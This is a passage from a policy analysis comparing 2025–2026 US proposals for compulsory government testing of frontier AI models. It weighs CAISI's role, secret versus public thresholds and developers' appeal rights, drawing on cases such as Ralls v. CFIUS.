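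| Proposal | Who tests or audits | When | Power over the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, for comparison | Federal officials, with a classified benchmark | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None under the order |
| Warner's September bill | The government | 45 days before release | Compulsory access |
| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | Tests in a secure environment set up under the bill | Before deployment | Compulsory testing |
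| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | A programme in the Department of Energy | Before deployment | No deployment without taking part; fines of at least $1 million a day |
| Bipartisan House draft of June | Independent organisations licensed by CAISI | Safety report before deployment, plus audits | $1 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Audits; incident reports within 72 hours | Government can block dangerous models |
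| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Most measures start 18 months after the bill becomes law | Government can block dangerous models |

Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* quotes Josh Hawley, a Republican, describing his 2025 bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, as "pretty modest". The original version was stricter than that suggests, because it would have barred developers that refused to take part from deploying their models. The Department of Energy would be a practical choice to run the tests. It runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it already has secure computers and staff used to working with secrets, but it would still need people who know how to test language models.

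The House draft would build on CAISI. Developers would report accidents to it, and it would license the private organisations that audit developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which the main state duties begin, the draft's $1 million fine would be only 0.2% of a year's revenue, far below the EU's maximum. A company might rationally pay the fine to avoid a long delay, unless the government could count each day or each user as a separate violation.

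The FRONTIER Act is stronger on openness. It would create a public register of large frontier developers and have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on whether auditors remain independent of the companies they audit. Singapore's accreditation programme has no such check. Three of the act's four definitions of a critical safety incident require no actual harm, so developers would have to report some near misses. But the government could act only on large events, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill. It might therefore learn of a worrying test result but be unable to do much about it.

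Supporters of these bills disagree about who should do the testing. FRONTIER Act co-sponsor Lori Trahan wants AI oversight in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", rather than in the national security agencies. The argument for the NSA is that it has rare expertise in hacking and can handle secrets. A law could divide the work, with the NSA designing secret cyber tests and a civilian agency making decisions that companies can challenge.

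Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. The clearest new demand for a law since the November elections is Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026), which calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft also wants governments to build on standards already emerging in the industry, while keeping authority over what the law requires. Using these standards would save time, but it could let companies write much of the test before the law takes effect.

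### Was CAISI's experience used?

CAISI and its predecessor had been testing models for well over a year when the June order was signed. If voluntary testing builds the skills a government needs in an emergency, this was the time to use them, but the order gave CAISI no role of its own. A few days later, according to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.

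No public evidence connects a CAISI test to the export controls on Fable 5 or the approval of GPT-5.6. CAISI may still have done important work in private, since its staff could have tested either model before those decisions and the government would have had no duty to announce it. The later plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House suggests that their experience was in demand.

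The argument that voluntary testing prepares a government for binding rules has a weakness, because the president can give the most important decisions to another agency even after an institute has trained excellent testers. A law could prevent this by naming the institute and its duties, as the House draft would. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would instead set up a new programme in a different department, and that programme might have to hire CAISI's staff to avoid repeating CAISI's early work.

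### Did voluntary promises weaken the push for a law?

Legislators kept pursuing compulsory testing in 2026 once a voluntary scheme was in place, although critics of voluntary testing would expect them to lose interest. Warner announced a bill for compulsory testing seven weeks after the June order, and the FRONTIER Act had been introduced by early August. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing in September, and Microsoft did the same in December.

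The voluntary scheme may have made some companies more interested in a law. Developers could easily have accepted a predictable 30-day test, but they instead faced sudden export controls and a secret framework, so a law with clear deadlines could look attractive by comparison. The timing fits this explanation, but the summer's hacking incidents could also have changed companies' minds, and each company may have wanted a law that suited it.

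The September accord is more likely to have helped opponents of a law. Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continued to oppose. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rapid technological change had made earlier legislative ideas obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Anyone who wanted to wait could now point to a signed promise by six leading companies. The accord gave Trump and Cruz a better argument but probably did not change their positions. Trump already opposed legislation, and Cruz had been satisfied with self-policing since at least the spring.

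The privacy bill of 2015 also failed after years of voluntary promises, although no member of Congress would sponsor it. Frontier AI legislation has many sponsors, but Congress has not agreed on one bill and the president is unwilling to sign one.

### Can a secret test become a legal standard?

Some secrecy is unavoidable, because developers could train their models on published hacking tasks. But a developer can't comply with a legal duty if it can't find out whether the duty applies. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified American threshold with the EU's public criteria, which let a developer estimate from a model's training compute whether extra duties will apply.

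Older export controls suggest a compromise. De Mooy explains that for decades the US government published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, but kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could do something similar for AI. For example, they might announce that a model is covered if it can break into a well-defended company network without human help, but keep the networks used in the test secret. Developers could then build their own versions of the test and roughly predict the result before asking the government.

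A threshold based on training compute would be easier to publish, because a developer knows the figure in advance. But compute is a crude measure. Better methods can produce the same ability with less compute, and further training can make a model more dangerous without taking it over the limit. De Mooy therefore suggests using a compute threshold only to decide which models need a closer look.

A company would also need a way to challenge a bad result. The June order creates no rights that a developer can enforce in court, which matters less while participation is voluntary. Under a binding law, De Mooy would require a written explanation, with only narrow deletions for security, and an appeal to a different authority. A federal appeals court faced a similar problem in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). It ruled that the government had to show a Chinese-owned company the unclassified evidence behind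 an order to sell its wind farms and let the company respond, but could withhold the classified evidence. A developer might win the same treatment, but that would help little if the whole case against its model rested on a secret score.

Liu's proposal would make a secret score easier to trust. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, would independently assess the evaluation standards. Their staff already work with classified material, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day review, but the centres could do much of the work before a model arrived. They could also repeat the NSA's test on the same model to see whether the results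 matched.

De Mooy also wants the developer to be free to release its model if officials have not finished their review within the maximum period, unless the government uses a specific legal power and explains why. This would stop a review from becoming an indefinite ban. But it would also give a developer a reason to cooperate slowly, so the period should start only when the testers have everything they need.
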